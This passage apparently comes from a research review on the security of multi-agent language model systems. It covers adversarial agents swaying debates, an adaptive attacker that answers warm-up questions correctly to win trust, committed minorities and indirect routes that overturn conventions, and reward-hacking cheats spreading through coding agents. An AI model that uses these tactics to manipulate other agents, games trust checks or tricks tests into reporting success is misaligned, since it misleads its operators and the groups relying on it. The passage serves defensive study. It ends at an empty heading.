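The peer pull ψ is the weight of the neighbours' beliefs in an agent's final belief. If γ is 0, ψ is 1 whatever α is, so an agent that is slow to change its mind only delays the takeover. If γ is above 0, the agent's starting belief is added back in every round and keeps a weight of 1 − ψ in its final belief.

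The update is then a contraction with c = 1 − γ and has only one fixed point. If all honest agents start from the same belief, none of them can move more than a fraction ψ of the way to the attacker's belief. An agent would move that far only if all its neighbours had fully adopted the attacker's belief.

### The attacker's position in the network

Suppose five honest agents debate with one attacker. Each honest agent has a peer pull of 0.5 and pays equal attention to all its neighbours. The honest agents start at 0% for a false answer, while the attacker stays at 100%. How far the honest agents move depends on which agents each one hears.

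In a star network, one agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, called leaves, which hear only the hub. If the attacker is the hub, each honest agent's belief settles at 0.5 × 100% = 50%. In a full network, where everyone hears everyone, the attacker gets a fifth of each honest agent's attention, so the honest belief h satisfies h = 0.5(20% + 0.8h), which gives 16.7%. If the attacker is a leaf in a star, the honest hub settles at 12.5% and the other leaves at half of that, 6.25%.

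| Attacker's position | Honest agents' average belief in the false answer | Attacker's share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 50% | 58% |
| Full network | 16.7% | 31% |
| Leaf of a star | 7.5% | 23% |

The last column follows from the formulas of Abedini and colleagues, who define the attacker's share as the change in the average final belief of all six agents when the attacker's starting belief changes by one unit. This average includes the attacker's own belief, which contributes a sixth, or 17%, even if the other agents ignore it. The middle column is the displacement of the honest agents.

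With a peer pull of 0.5, an attacker at the hub determines more than half of the outcome. In the full network, an attacker would need two thirds of every honest agent's attention to do the same. An attacker at a leaf could not do it even with the hub's entire attention.

### Attacks on real debates

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. The agents answered 100 multiple-choice questions from each of two datasets, one about common sense and one about choosing the right software tool for a request. They first answered alone, then debated for ten rounds, stating a probability for every option each time. The researchers prompted the attacker to treat a random wrong answer as its own belief and keep defending it. The agents never saw the equations, which the researchers fitted to the stated probabilities afterwards.

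Attack success is the fraction of honest agents that start with the right answer and end with a wrong one, measured on the questions that all honest agents answer correctly when there is no attacker. In groups of six, it averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in the full network and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf.

These attack success numbers count honest agents that switch answers. They look very close to the shares of 58%, 31% and 23%, but those shares count the attacker's own belief and depend on a peer pull of 0.5, which is only an example. In the worked example of a full network, every honest agent would still give the right answer a probability of 83%, so none would switch and attack success would be zero. A measured success of 0.33 therefore suggests that some agents moved much further than others. The experiment supports the predicted order of the three positions, but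 not the exact shares.

### How well the model fits

When Abedini and colleagues fitted the model to whole debates, it explained 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the language model and dataset. When they fitted it only up to round 7, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. But beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so predicting no change after round 7 might also do well on this second test.

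*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring predictions of the changes from one round to the next. In the experiment, three agents in a ring diagnosed diseases from symptoms. The Friedkin–Johnsen model explained 30% to 37% of the variation in these changes in the debates it was fitted to, and at most 12% in other debates.

Some debates also produced beliefs that the model rules out, because a weighted average of starting and current beliefs can never leave the range of the starting beliefs. In one debate between copies of Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting value. The probability of the correct disease went more than 0.10 above the starting range in 77% of Llama's debates, but in only about a quarter of those with the other two language models.

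Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a belief that an agent keeps moving towards, no matter what it said at first. For Llama, the anchor explained 44% of the changes in new debates. For gpt-oss-20b, it predicted changes less accurately than always guessing the average change, so the evidence for a hidden anchor comes mainly from Llama.

Agents' starting opinions may hardly matter on contested topics. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, gave 30 agents opinions on climate change, vaccines or gun control and let them exchange posts. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which gives weight to starting opinions, predicted the results no better than DeGroot's, and that weight never exceeded 0.04. Including a pull towards one opinion shared by all copies of a language model reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up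 to 88%. Part of this pull may come from measuring opinions by comparing posts with reference texts.

The two findings may be compatible. Abedini and colleagues let honest agents work out their own first answers, which were probably close to those the model tends to give. Probine and colleagues assigned the first opinions, so an agent could start far from the answer the model tends to give.

A shared pull towards the model's bias also limits what a stubborn member can do, because the pull acts in every round, just as a starting belief does. In the fits by Probine and colleagues, the peer pull is the weight on neighbours divided by the total weight on everything except the agent's current opinion. It ranges from about 0.01 for Llama 3.1 to 0.49 for Gemma 3, both on gun control. Unlike a pull towards starting beliefs, the shared pull moves the group towards the model's bias even when no agent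 is corrupted, so an attacker who wants that outcome has little left to do.

Attachment to a starting belief can limit this kind of drift too. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tracks each agent's belief with an explicit formula and finds that every model tested distorts the opinions that pass through it. The GPT models exaggerated both sides, while Llama shifted all opinions downwards. When agents simply averaged opinions, uneven distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Agents on the same models that kept some attachment to their starting belief stayed much closer to where undistorted messages would have taken them.

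### Defences and their costs

The formulas suggest three ways to weaken an attacker: adding honest agents, lowering the peer pull, and reducing the attention the attacker gets. Abedini and colleagues tested all three.

Going from four agents to eight generally reduced attack success. In a full network with equal attention and a peer pull of 0.5, the displacement of the honest agents falls from 25% to 12.5%. The larger group needs more computation, since eight agents send 56 pairwise messages per round, compared with 12 for four agents. The defence also relies on attention to the attacker falling as the group grows, which may not happen if the attacker is unusually persuasive.

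Adding agents should not help against an attacker at the hub, because each leaf still hears only from the attacker. The attacker's share falls from 63% to 56% only because its own belief counts for less in a larger average. In the experiments, larger groups helped a little even with the attacker at the hub, which the model does not explain.

Prompts that made honest agents more stubborn, for example by instructing them to examine a claim step by step before accepting it, generally reduced attack success. Making honest agents more persuasive helped most consistently. Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, remained vulnerable regardless of its prompt.

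Stubborn agents are also harder to correct. Lowering the peer pull from 0.5 to 0.25 in the full network of six reduces the honest agents' displacement from 17% to 6%, but it does the same to the influence of a lone agent that insists on the right answer. The group also settles further from agreement, with almost three quarters of the difference between two honest agents' starting beliefs remaining, up from about half.

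Trust weights avoid this by targeting unreliable agents. In the version that Abedini and colleagues tested, the system's owner scores each agent on questions with known answers and attaches the score to that agent's messages. The owner prompts the other agents to rely mainly on these scores. The owner can set the scores in a warm-up of ten such questions, where each agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives 0.64. Alternatively, the owner can start every agent at 0.5 and update the scores on a random 20% of the questions during the debates. The table shows attack success averaged over both datasets and all three positions, for one setting of the agents' stubbornness and persuasiveness.

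| Model | No trust weights | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker adapts | Both, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

An attacker that always gives wrong answers loses its influence after the warm-up. An adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts giving wrong answers, and the trust it has gained makes it far more effective than it would be without the defence. Random checks undo much of the damage, but three of the five models still do worse than with no trust weights. The adaptive attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up, and a real attacker might not know this.

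The defence also needs questions whose answers the owner already knows, and these must resemble the questions that matter. It relies on an owner whom everyone trusts, although the attack is meant for open networks without a central authority. The owner scores agents only on the answers they give before the debate, so an attacker could answer correctly at first, argue for something else once the debate begins, and remain trusted.

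### Groups that never agree

By contrast, corrupted agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), by Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, stopped groups from settling on a value but hardly ever led them to a corrupted one.

In this experiment, agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason that everyone could read, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result. A consensus was valid only if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

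Even when no agent was corrupted, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Although there were no malicious agents in these runs, warning Qwen3-14B that there might be some lowered its rate to 59.1%, from 75.4% when the prompt did not mention them.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, using Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent made successful agreement rare. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and invalid consensus remained uncommon.

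The task itself allows agreement. The Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message, so simple programs could have agreed immediately on the median of the first round's proposals. The median might not be a number that an honest agent started with, but it would lie within the honest agents' range.

Several differences between the tasks help explain why corrupted agents caused deadlock in one study and wrong answers in the other:

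- **The attacker's goal.** Abedini and colleagues told the attacker to promote one wrong answer. Berdoz and colleagues told theirs to prevent agreement, so a deadlock counted as a win.
- **Something to argue about.** A wrong answer to a factual question can come with a convincing argument. No number between 0 and 50 was better than any other, so an attacker had no evidence to offer for its choice.
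- **The way a debate ends.** Abedini and colleagues stopped after ten rounds and counted each agent's answer, whether or not the group agreed. In the number game, the Byzantine agents' votes counted towards the total. If three or four of them never voted to stop, all eight honest agents had to do so in the same round.
- **What counts as corruption.** A Byzantine agent could persuade the group to adopt one honest agent's number instead of another's, and the result would still count as valid.

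Model size is a less likely explanation, because Ministral 3 14B is about as large as Qwen3-14B and was easy to persuade. Berdoz and colleagues ran each configuration 25 times and tested only one adversarial strategy, so a strategy designed to promote a particular number might have worked better.

### Byzantine methods for language models

Robust aggregation rules combine numbers, but language model agents exchange text. Recent protocols therefore have agents turn each answer into a score first.

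Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, divide the agents into workers and evaluators. Workers answer independently. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts, and sends its scores to the other evaluators. The evaluators then combine each answer's scores using the geometric median and choose the answer with the best combined score.

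With a single score out of 100, this is the ordinary median. Suppose three honest evaluators give a good answer 80, 82 and 85 and a corrupted worker's answer 20, 25 and 30, while two corrupted evaluators each give the good answer 0 and the corrupted one 100. The good answer has the higher median, 80 compared with 30, even though its average is lower, 49.4 compared with 55. Earlier protocols held a vote on one leader's answer in each round, so a series of corrupted leaders could cause long delays. Jo and Park's protocol has no leader, but it needs an honest majority in both groups.

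Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt the idea behind W-MSR, which discards extreme values from neighbours. Their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, works without evaluators. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It scores each answer for correctness, including its own.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
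4. It writes a new answer using its own answer, the remaining ones and their scores.

The receiver judges every message itself, so a corrupted agent gains nothing by claiming to be certain. An earlier protocol, CP-WBFT, relies on agents' self-reported confidence. Lee and colleagues compared the two protocols in groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and an adversary that always reported full confidence. On 100 mathematics problems, most of the honest agents ended with the right answer in 78% to 79% of cases with the new protocol, compared with 38% to 49% with CP-WBFT.

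The new protocol protected strong agents more than it improved them. In that test, the strong agents were right about 80% of the time both before and after the debate. On problems from a harder mathematics competition, weak agents gained 3 to 15 percentage points and strong agents lost 5 to 10. In another test, four copies of GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries. Each copy solved every problem alone, but after the debate they were right on 93% of the problems, compared with 10% under CP-WBFT. A six-round debate among seven agents also takes 91 calls to a language model, compared with seven if each agent simply answers.

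Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, which ensures that at least one agent's answer can still reach everyone after each agent discards up to F messages. But that agent could be corrupted, because the condition does not determine whose messages are kept. The classical guarantee against Byzantine agents is stricter. In a fully connected network, it requires at least 3F + 1 agents, or ten for F = 3, while Lee and colleagues used seven.

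Their agents can cope with fewer because they have evidence beyond one another's messages. They can check a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, whereas a sensor in W-MSR cannot tell whether a neighbour's temperature is correct. The protection therefore depends on how well the agents check. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong despite reliable neighbours. Their adversary repeated stored answers from a weak model, which is a much easier test than arguments written to fool the agents that score them.

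### Random agents with shared weaknesses

Classical Byzantine guarantees assume that honest agents follow the protocol and that at most f agents are corrupted. Berdoz and colleagues note that these guarantees cover deterministic algorithms, and that it is unclear how they apply to language models, whose decisions are partly random. The number of corrupted agents can also grow while the agents work. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a single compromised agent can compromise the whole network by spreading malicious intent through the trust between agents.

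*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that agents with different prompts or roles may still share biases or fall for the same malicious instructions, especially if they use related models. Suppose each of seven agents is wrong on 10% of questions. A majority is wrong on only about 0.3% if their mistakes are independent, but on 10% if they all make the same mistakes, and adding more copies does not help. A message that can deceive one agent may also deceive the others, which would raise the number of compromised agents, f, from 1 to all n at once.

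The paper's remedy is to measure how often pairs of agents fail together on a given kind of task and take this into account when choosing which agents must approve a decision. Using different models may help, but it does not guarantee that the agents fail independently. The paper cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program still failed on the same inputs.

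### Keeping test adversaries adversarial

All these tests depend on corrupted agents trying to do harm, and language models are often bad at this. Agents prompted to sabotage a group tend to drift towards cooperation over many rounds. A group may then appear robust only because its adversaries have stopped attacking. If the adversaries in these experiments drifted too, the measured attack success underestimates the danger, and the defences may look better than they are.

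*The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) describes a way to make agents more consistently uncooperative. One component generates several plans for an agent, a second removes those that break the rules of the task, and a third ranks the rest. A fourth adapts the chosen plan as the conversation develops, so the agent doesn't depend on a single instruction at the start.

Berdoz and colleagues repeated the Byzantine agents' instructions in every round, which should also reduce drift. Lee and colleagues used stored answers, which cannot drift but cannot respond to what the honest agents write.

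## Conventions in populations of language model agents

A convention, such as the name a group uses for a tool, works only because the other members use it too. Agents therefore can't check whether a convention is right, as debating agents sometimes can with an answer. An honest agent does best by following the majority, which keeps an established convention stable. The same habit lets a committed minority overturn the convention if the minority is large enough and promotes a single alternative.

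### The naming game

Most research on this question uses the naming game, which Luc Steels proposed in 1995. In the version that Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, describe, each agent keeps a list of names for an object. All lists start empty, and each step works as follows:

1. The simulation picks two agents at random, a speaker and a listener.
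2. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the listener knows the name, both agents delete all their other names.
4. If the listener doesn't know the name, it adds the name to its list.

No agent sees more than its own conversations, yet the whole group ends up with the same single name.

A simpler version, in which only the listener changes its list, shows why two names, A and B, produce two stable states. An agent that knows only B adds A when it hears A. If it hears A again next, it drops B, but if it hears B, it drops A. It therefore has to hear A twice in a row to change sides. If A makes up a share a of all names spoken, the numbers of agents that know only A, both names and only B settle in the ratio

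a² : a(1 − a) : (1 − a)².

If a is 20%, for example, this ratio is 1 : 4 : 16. Agents that know both names say A half the time, so agents in this ratio say A 3 times in 21, or 14% of the time. This is less than 20%, and A's share keeps falling until nobody uses it. If A starts above 50%, the same process eliminates B. An even split is also a fixed point, but any small imbalance grows.

### Committed minorities

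Now let a fraction p of the agents always say A. The group is in balance when

a = p + (1 − p) · a(1 + a)/(2(1 − a + a²)),

where the last fraction is how often the other agents say A. One solution is a = 1, where everyone uses A. The others satisfy

p = a(1 − 2a)/(2 − a).

With p = 5%, the solutions are 12.5% and 40%. A group that starts with everyone else on B settles at 12.5%, so B remains the usual name. The 40% solution is unstable, and a group pushed well past it continues to 100%. As p grows, the two solutions move closer together until they meet at p = 7.2%. Above this value, the group continues until everyone uses A.

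This agrees with the critical mass of about 7% that Mistry and colleagues report for this version. In the basic game, where speakers also delete names after a success, Jierui Xie and colleagues found a critical mass of about 10% in 2011. Once everyone uses A, that state remains stable even if the committed agents leave.

The exact threshold depends on the rules, but Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, still found one when they varied how speakers and listeners respond. Above the threshold, the time a committed minority needs to convert the group grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, roughly doubling between a thousand agents and a million.

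Damon Centola and colleagues tested the idea on people in 2018. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), 194 participants in ten groups played a repeated online game, and the critical mass was about 25% of a group. The same review reports critical masses from 3.5% to 40% across other studies and models.

*Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) simulates people who talk in groups instead of pairs. One committed individual overturned the convention in a population of 327 when the others had only a limited tendency to accept an agreement in their group. When they always accepted it, the convention survived.

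### How language model agents agree on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a version of this game. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from the same list, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points it had earned. The prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger group.

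Groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from settled on a shared letter with all four models tested. Groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents. Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

No letter was inherently better than another, but groups settled on some much more often than others. This was partly because individual agents already preferred certain letters. When A was on the list, for example, agents overwhelmingly chose it first, and the group always settled on it. But groups also favoured some letters even when their members had shown no individual preference.

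Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the letters Q and M. The agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. After a match they almost always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched to their partner's.

By the third interaction, the agents chose M 56.3% of the time. This preference for M came partly from agents that had failed twice. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had played Q against M and then M against Q went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. A test of an agent's first choice cannot detect this asymmetry, because it appears only after certain sequences of interactions. As M becomes more common, more agents succeed with it, which strengthens the bias.

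### Larger groups are more predictable

Running a language model for every choice takes too much computation in large groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) therefore replaces the running models with stored probabilities. With two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers described each memory to the model once and recorded its probability of choosing each word. Simulated agents then chose words using these probabilities, which the paper calls a policy. The results closely matched those from running the models directly.

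The experiments covered 11 pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed the agents' initial preference, and sometimes produced a preference where there had been none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". With "her" and "his", groups of QwQ or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT or Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with almost the same tendencies.

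For every model and word pair, larger groups chose the favoured word more reliably. At four increasing group sizes, GPT agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of runs. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Large groups are predictable because chance matters less in them. In a small group, a few early matches can decide which word wins. In a very large one, these accidents average out, and every run follows nearly the same path. Flint and colleagues describe the state of such a group by the share x_k of agents that have each possible memory k. A collective fixed point satisfies

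x_k = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Full agreement on either word is a fixed point. In most cases, either both are stable, or only agreement on the favoured word is. If both are stable, a large group that starts with empty memories still always reaches the favoured word, which is called the strong convention. The other word is the weak convention.

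*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) questions whether the result is a norm at all if every large group reaches the same word, and notes that payoffs for matching are already known to produce conventions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) supports part of this criticism. In its experiment, six models reached agreement by the earliest point at which the test could detect it. For the five with complete records, the agents matched in every one of the first 20 interactions, always on the same name out of ten, because they already shared a preference for it.

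These objections concern where the agreement comes from, not how many committed agents it takes to overturn it. A shared preference for one word can make a convention harder or easier to overturn, depending on which word the group currently uses.

### Critical masses from 2% to 67%

To measure the critical mass needed to overturn a convention, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added agents that always used the other. The group settled into a mixed state when the added agents were fewer than the critical mass, and everyone adopted the new letter when there were more.

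The critical mass ranged from 2% with Llama 3, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. It was larger when the established letter was the strong convention. The human figure of 25% is therefore a poor guide to how many corrupted agents a group of language models can tolerate.

Differences between the tests may explain some of this range. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with a memory of three interactions, while the others had 24 agents with a memory of five. For the other models, a convention also had to fall within 30 rounds to count as overturned, so a smaller minority might have succeeded given more time.

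Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simple agents that copy the majority of what they have recently seen around them. Committed agents could move through the network by swapping places with neighbours. In many settings, the whole group eventually adopted the committed agents' convention, and movement sped this up the most. These agents were not language models, but the result shows that a critical mass measured in a short test may not hold over a long deployment.

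### Attacks through a third convention

An attacker may need fewer agents if the group can adopt a third convention on the way to the one the attacker wants. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of attack. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper's finding that larger sets of conventions open indirect routes between equilibria, which change how hard an attack is.

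Suppose moving a group directly from convention A to B requires 30% of its agents to be committed, but moving it from A to C requires only 10%, and from C to B 12%. An attacker controlling 12% of the agents cannot replace A with B directly, but its agents can promote C until everyone uses it, then switch to promoting B. The same agents carry out both steps, so the attacker needs only enough for the harder one.

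Testing each pair of conventions separately could therefore overstate how stable a convention is. To measure how well convention A is protected against B, a tester would have to compare all the routes from A to B, including those through other conventions, and find the one whose hardest step needs the fewest agents.

### Position in the network

In all the language model experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues placed agents with the stored policies from Flint and colleagues on four kinds of network, with 1,000 to 100,000 agents:

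- a fully connected network, where everyone can meet everyone;
- a very uneven network, where agents have 8.6 links on average but a few hubs have up to 100;
- a nearly even network, with 4.8 links on average;
- a regular network, where every agent has exactly four links.

The attack experiments started with 10,000 agents, each with a memory of agreement on the same word. The researchers then replaced some of them with committed agents and looked for the smallest fraction that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median of these fractions over all models, word pairs and directions of attack.

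| Network | Committed agents at hubs | At random positions | At low-degree positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uneven | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Nearly even | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

On the very uneven network, an attacker needs about 260 of the 10,000 agents if they are at the hubs, 1,600 if they are at random positions, and almost 3,500 if they are at the positions with the fewest links.

Most of this difference disappears when counting conversations instead of agents. The simulation chose a random link for each interaction, so an agent with 40 links took part ten times as often as one with four. On the very uneven network, the best-connected 2.6% of agents, a random 16%, and the 35% with the fewest links each have about 16% of all places in conversations. On the nearly even network, the corresponding share is about 13% for all three positions. In a typical case, then, the outcome depends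 on how much of the group's conversation the committed agents take part in.

This also suggests that an operator could defend a population by limiting how many conversations any one agent takes part in, although Passaro and colleagues did not test a defence. The limit may have a drawback. In the table, the critical mass on the nearly even network is more than twice as high at hubs but somewhat lower at random positions.

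### The effect of sparse networks, and an exception

The next table compares the fully connected network with the regular one, with committed agents at random positions in both. Each number is the median critical mass across the word pairs.

| Model | Strong convention, four links | Strong convention, fully connected | Weak convention, four links | Weak convention, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
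| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

GPT and Phi groups were easier to overturn when each agent had only four partners, and for Phi the critical mass fell by more than half. QwQ groups also became easier to overturn, but only when the established word was the weak convention. A test in which every agent can meet every other would therefore make GPT and Phi groups look safer than they are in a sparse network.

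Llama does not follow this pattern. Its strong conventions were hardest to overturn on the regular network and easiest on the fully connected one. Its weak conventions were very easy to overturn on every network. On the two networks where the number of links varies between agents, 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the weak convention for six of nine word pairs. The study tested only four models, so it is hard to say whether Llama is a rare exception.

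The network can also affect how quickly a group agrees, and on which word, when no agent is corrupted. Agreement took up to 12 times as long on the regular network as on the fully connected one. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT. In one, all large, fully connected groups settled on "she" rather than "he", while groups of 100,000 agents with four links each always settled on "he".

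With the word pair "young" and "old", the fully connected Llama groups never reached agreement, but groups in which each agent had four fixed partners always did. Agreement failed again when the number of links stayed the same but the partners changed before every interaction. Neighbours who keep meeting can reinforce each other's choice, and here the group needed that reinforcement to agree.

### Conventions that dissolve without an attack

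In 15 of the test conditions, the critical mass was zero, meaning the convention collapsed without any committed agents even though all the agents started with memories of agreement. All 15 were Llama groups that started out agreeing on "her" instead of "his", or on "short" instead of "tall". Agreement on "short" collapsed on every network, and agreement on "her" collapsed on every network except the fully connected one. Ashery and colleagues had already seen a weak convention collapse this way in a small group of running Llama 3.1 agents.

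This can happen because even an agent that remembers only one word sometimes chooses the other. The other word spreads if each such choice leads, on average, to more than one further use of it, and the disturbance dies out if the average is less than one. Flint and colleagues test for this by calculating whether small departures from agreement grow or shrink. For two Llama pairs, agreement on either word was unstable, and large, fully connected groups remained in a mixed state.

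An attacker who wants a group to adopt the group's strong convention may therefore only have to wait. To establish an unstable weak one, the attacker would have to keep committed agents in place, because the group would abandon it after they left. In 27 conditions, however, overturning a convention required at least 95% of the agents to be committed. In seven of these, all with committed agents at low-degree positions, it required 100%.

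### Limits of these experiments

Flint and colleagues chose the word pairs from a test of social stereotypes because they expected models to be biased about them, so large differences between strong and weak conventions may be less common with neutral words.

The restriction to two words leaves out indirect attacks and probably overstates how many committed agents are needed. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (Pickering, Szymanski and Lim, 2015) found that in the classical naming game, fewer committed agents are needed as the number of competing words grows. A group that has not yet agreed is therefore an easier target than one with a single established name.

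Each agent also remembered only five interactions. A new word can fill such a memory quickly, while an agent that remembered thousands of successful interactions might change more slowly. Longer memories could preserve traces of an attack after it ends. Longer memories are hard to test with stored policies, because each additional interaction multiplies the number of possible memories by about four, to about 1.4 million with ten interactions.

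The models in the attack experiments date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. The prompts for the stored policies required the models to choose a word before giving reasons, so they could not reason first. An agent that thinks before it answers might notice that a few partners never change their word, but it might still follow them, since matching earns points whatever the partners' motives. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and mixed groups might have different critical masses.

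Agents in the naming game have no reason to prefer one word over another except its chance of matching. Outside the laboratory, a convention can also be useful or harmful in itself. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes agents in a simulated world who began to call independent reviewers "cold hands", although nobody had asked them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Baronchelli cautions that the researchers ran each world only once, so it is unclear how reliably such expressions appear.

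*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) tracked names in about 2.6 million messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. The agents coined many names, but few became shared, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined the name. In follow-up experiments, separate groups settled on different names for objects with no distinguishing features, so agents do not always follow the same built-in preference. The attack experiments start from complete agreement, which seems to be rare in these open settings, so an attacker there may more often compete with many little-used names than with one that everyone shares.

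## Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

The guarantees in earlier sections hold only if f, the number of corrupted members, stays within a fixed limit. When agents read one another's work, f can exceed that limit, because an honest agent that sees another agent cheat may start cheating too. A fully connected group of ten can tolerate three Byzantine members, so a single member that converts three others is enough to exceed the limit.

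An agent can adopt a cheat from its context, the text it works from, without any change to its model's parameters. The effect may end when that text is gone.

### The condition for growth

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe this kind of spread as an epidemic. Suppose a corrupted agent passes its work to d others, on average, before it recovers or someone stops it, and each of them adopts the cheat with probability q. It then converts an average of

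R = dq

others. If R is below 1, one cheater leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cheaters in total, including itself. With d = 6 and q = 0.1, R is 0.6 and the total is 2.5. With q = 0.3, R is 1.8, and cheating may spread through much of the group, although it can still die out early by chance.

Some agents also cheat without having seen another agent cheat. Suppose a share s of agents does so in every round, and each cheater converts R agents in the next round. While cheating is rare, a cheating share of x becomes s + Rx in the next round, and the share settles at s/(1 − R) if R is below 1. This is the displacement bound e/(1 − c) with e = s and c = R. If R = 0.8 and 1% of agents cheat spontaneously in each round, the total cheating share settles at 5%.

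Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, calculate R for programmers that learn from earlier submissions. Each agent reads k programs that passed the tests. If a small share x of these are cheats, the agent sees one with a probability of about kx. Let θ be the probability that it then submits a cheat, and u the probability that an agent that has seen no cheats submits a program that passes. The share of cheats among the new passing programs is then about kxθ/u, so

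R = kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.6 if agents solve 80% of the problems honestly and 2 if they solve only 25%. Cheating can therefore die out on easy problems, where honest solutions crowd it out, and spread on hard ones, even if agents are equally willing to cheat on both.

Their experiments fit this pattern. They trained small models that tricked the testing software into reporting success, then showed these models' programs to other models as examples. Each later agent in a chain learned only from its predecessor's passing programs. Across all problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. But on problems a model solved in at most half its attempts, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and in some Gemini 3.1 Pro chains it grew. Comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive along these chains.

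R describes how cheating spreads when cheaters are rare, which may not be enough to predict how it spreads once there are more of them. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* that the probability of adopting a claim follows an S-shaped curve as more peers endorse it. If cheating spreads the same way, several cheaters together might convert many agents even if a lone cheater would convert none, much as it takes a critical mass to overturn a convention. Banerjee and Moghaddas also found that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish.

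### Copying an accepted cheat

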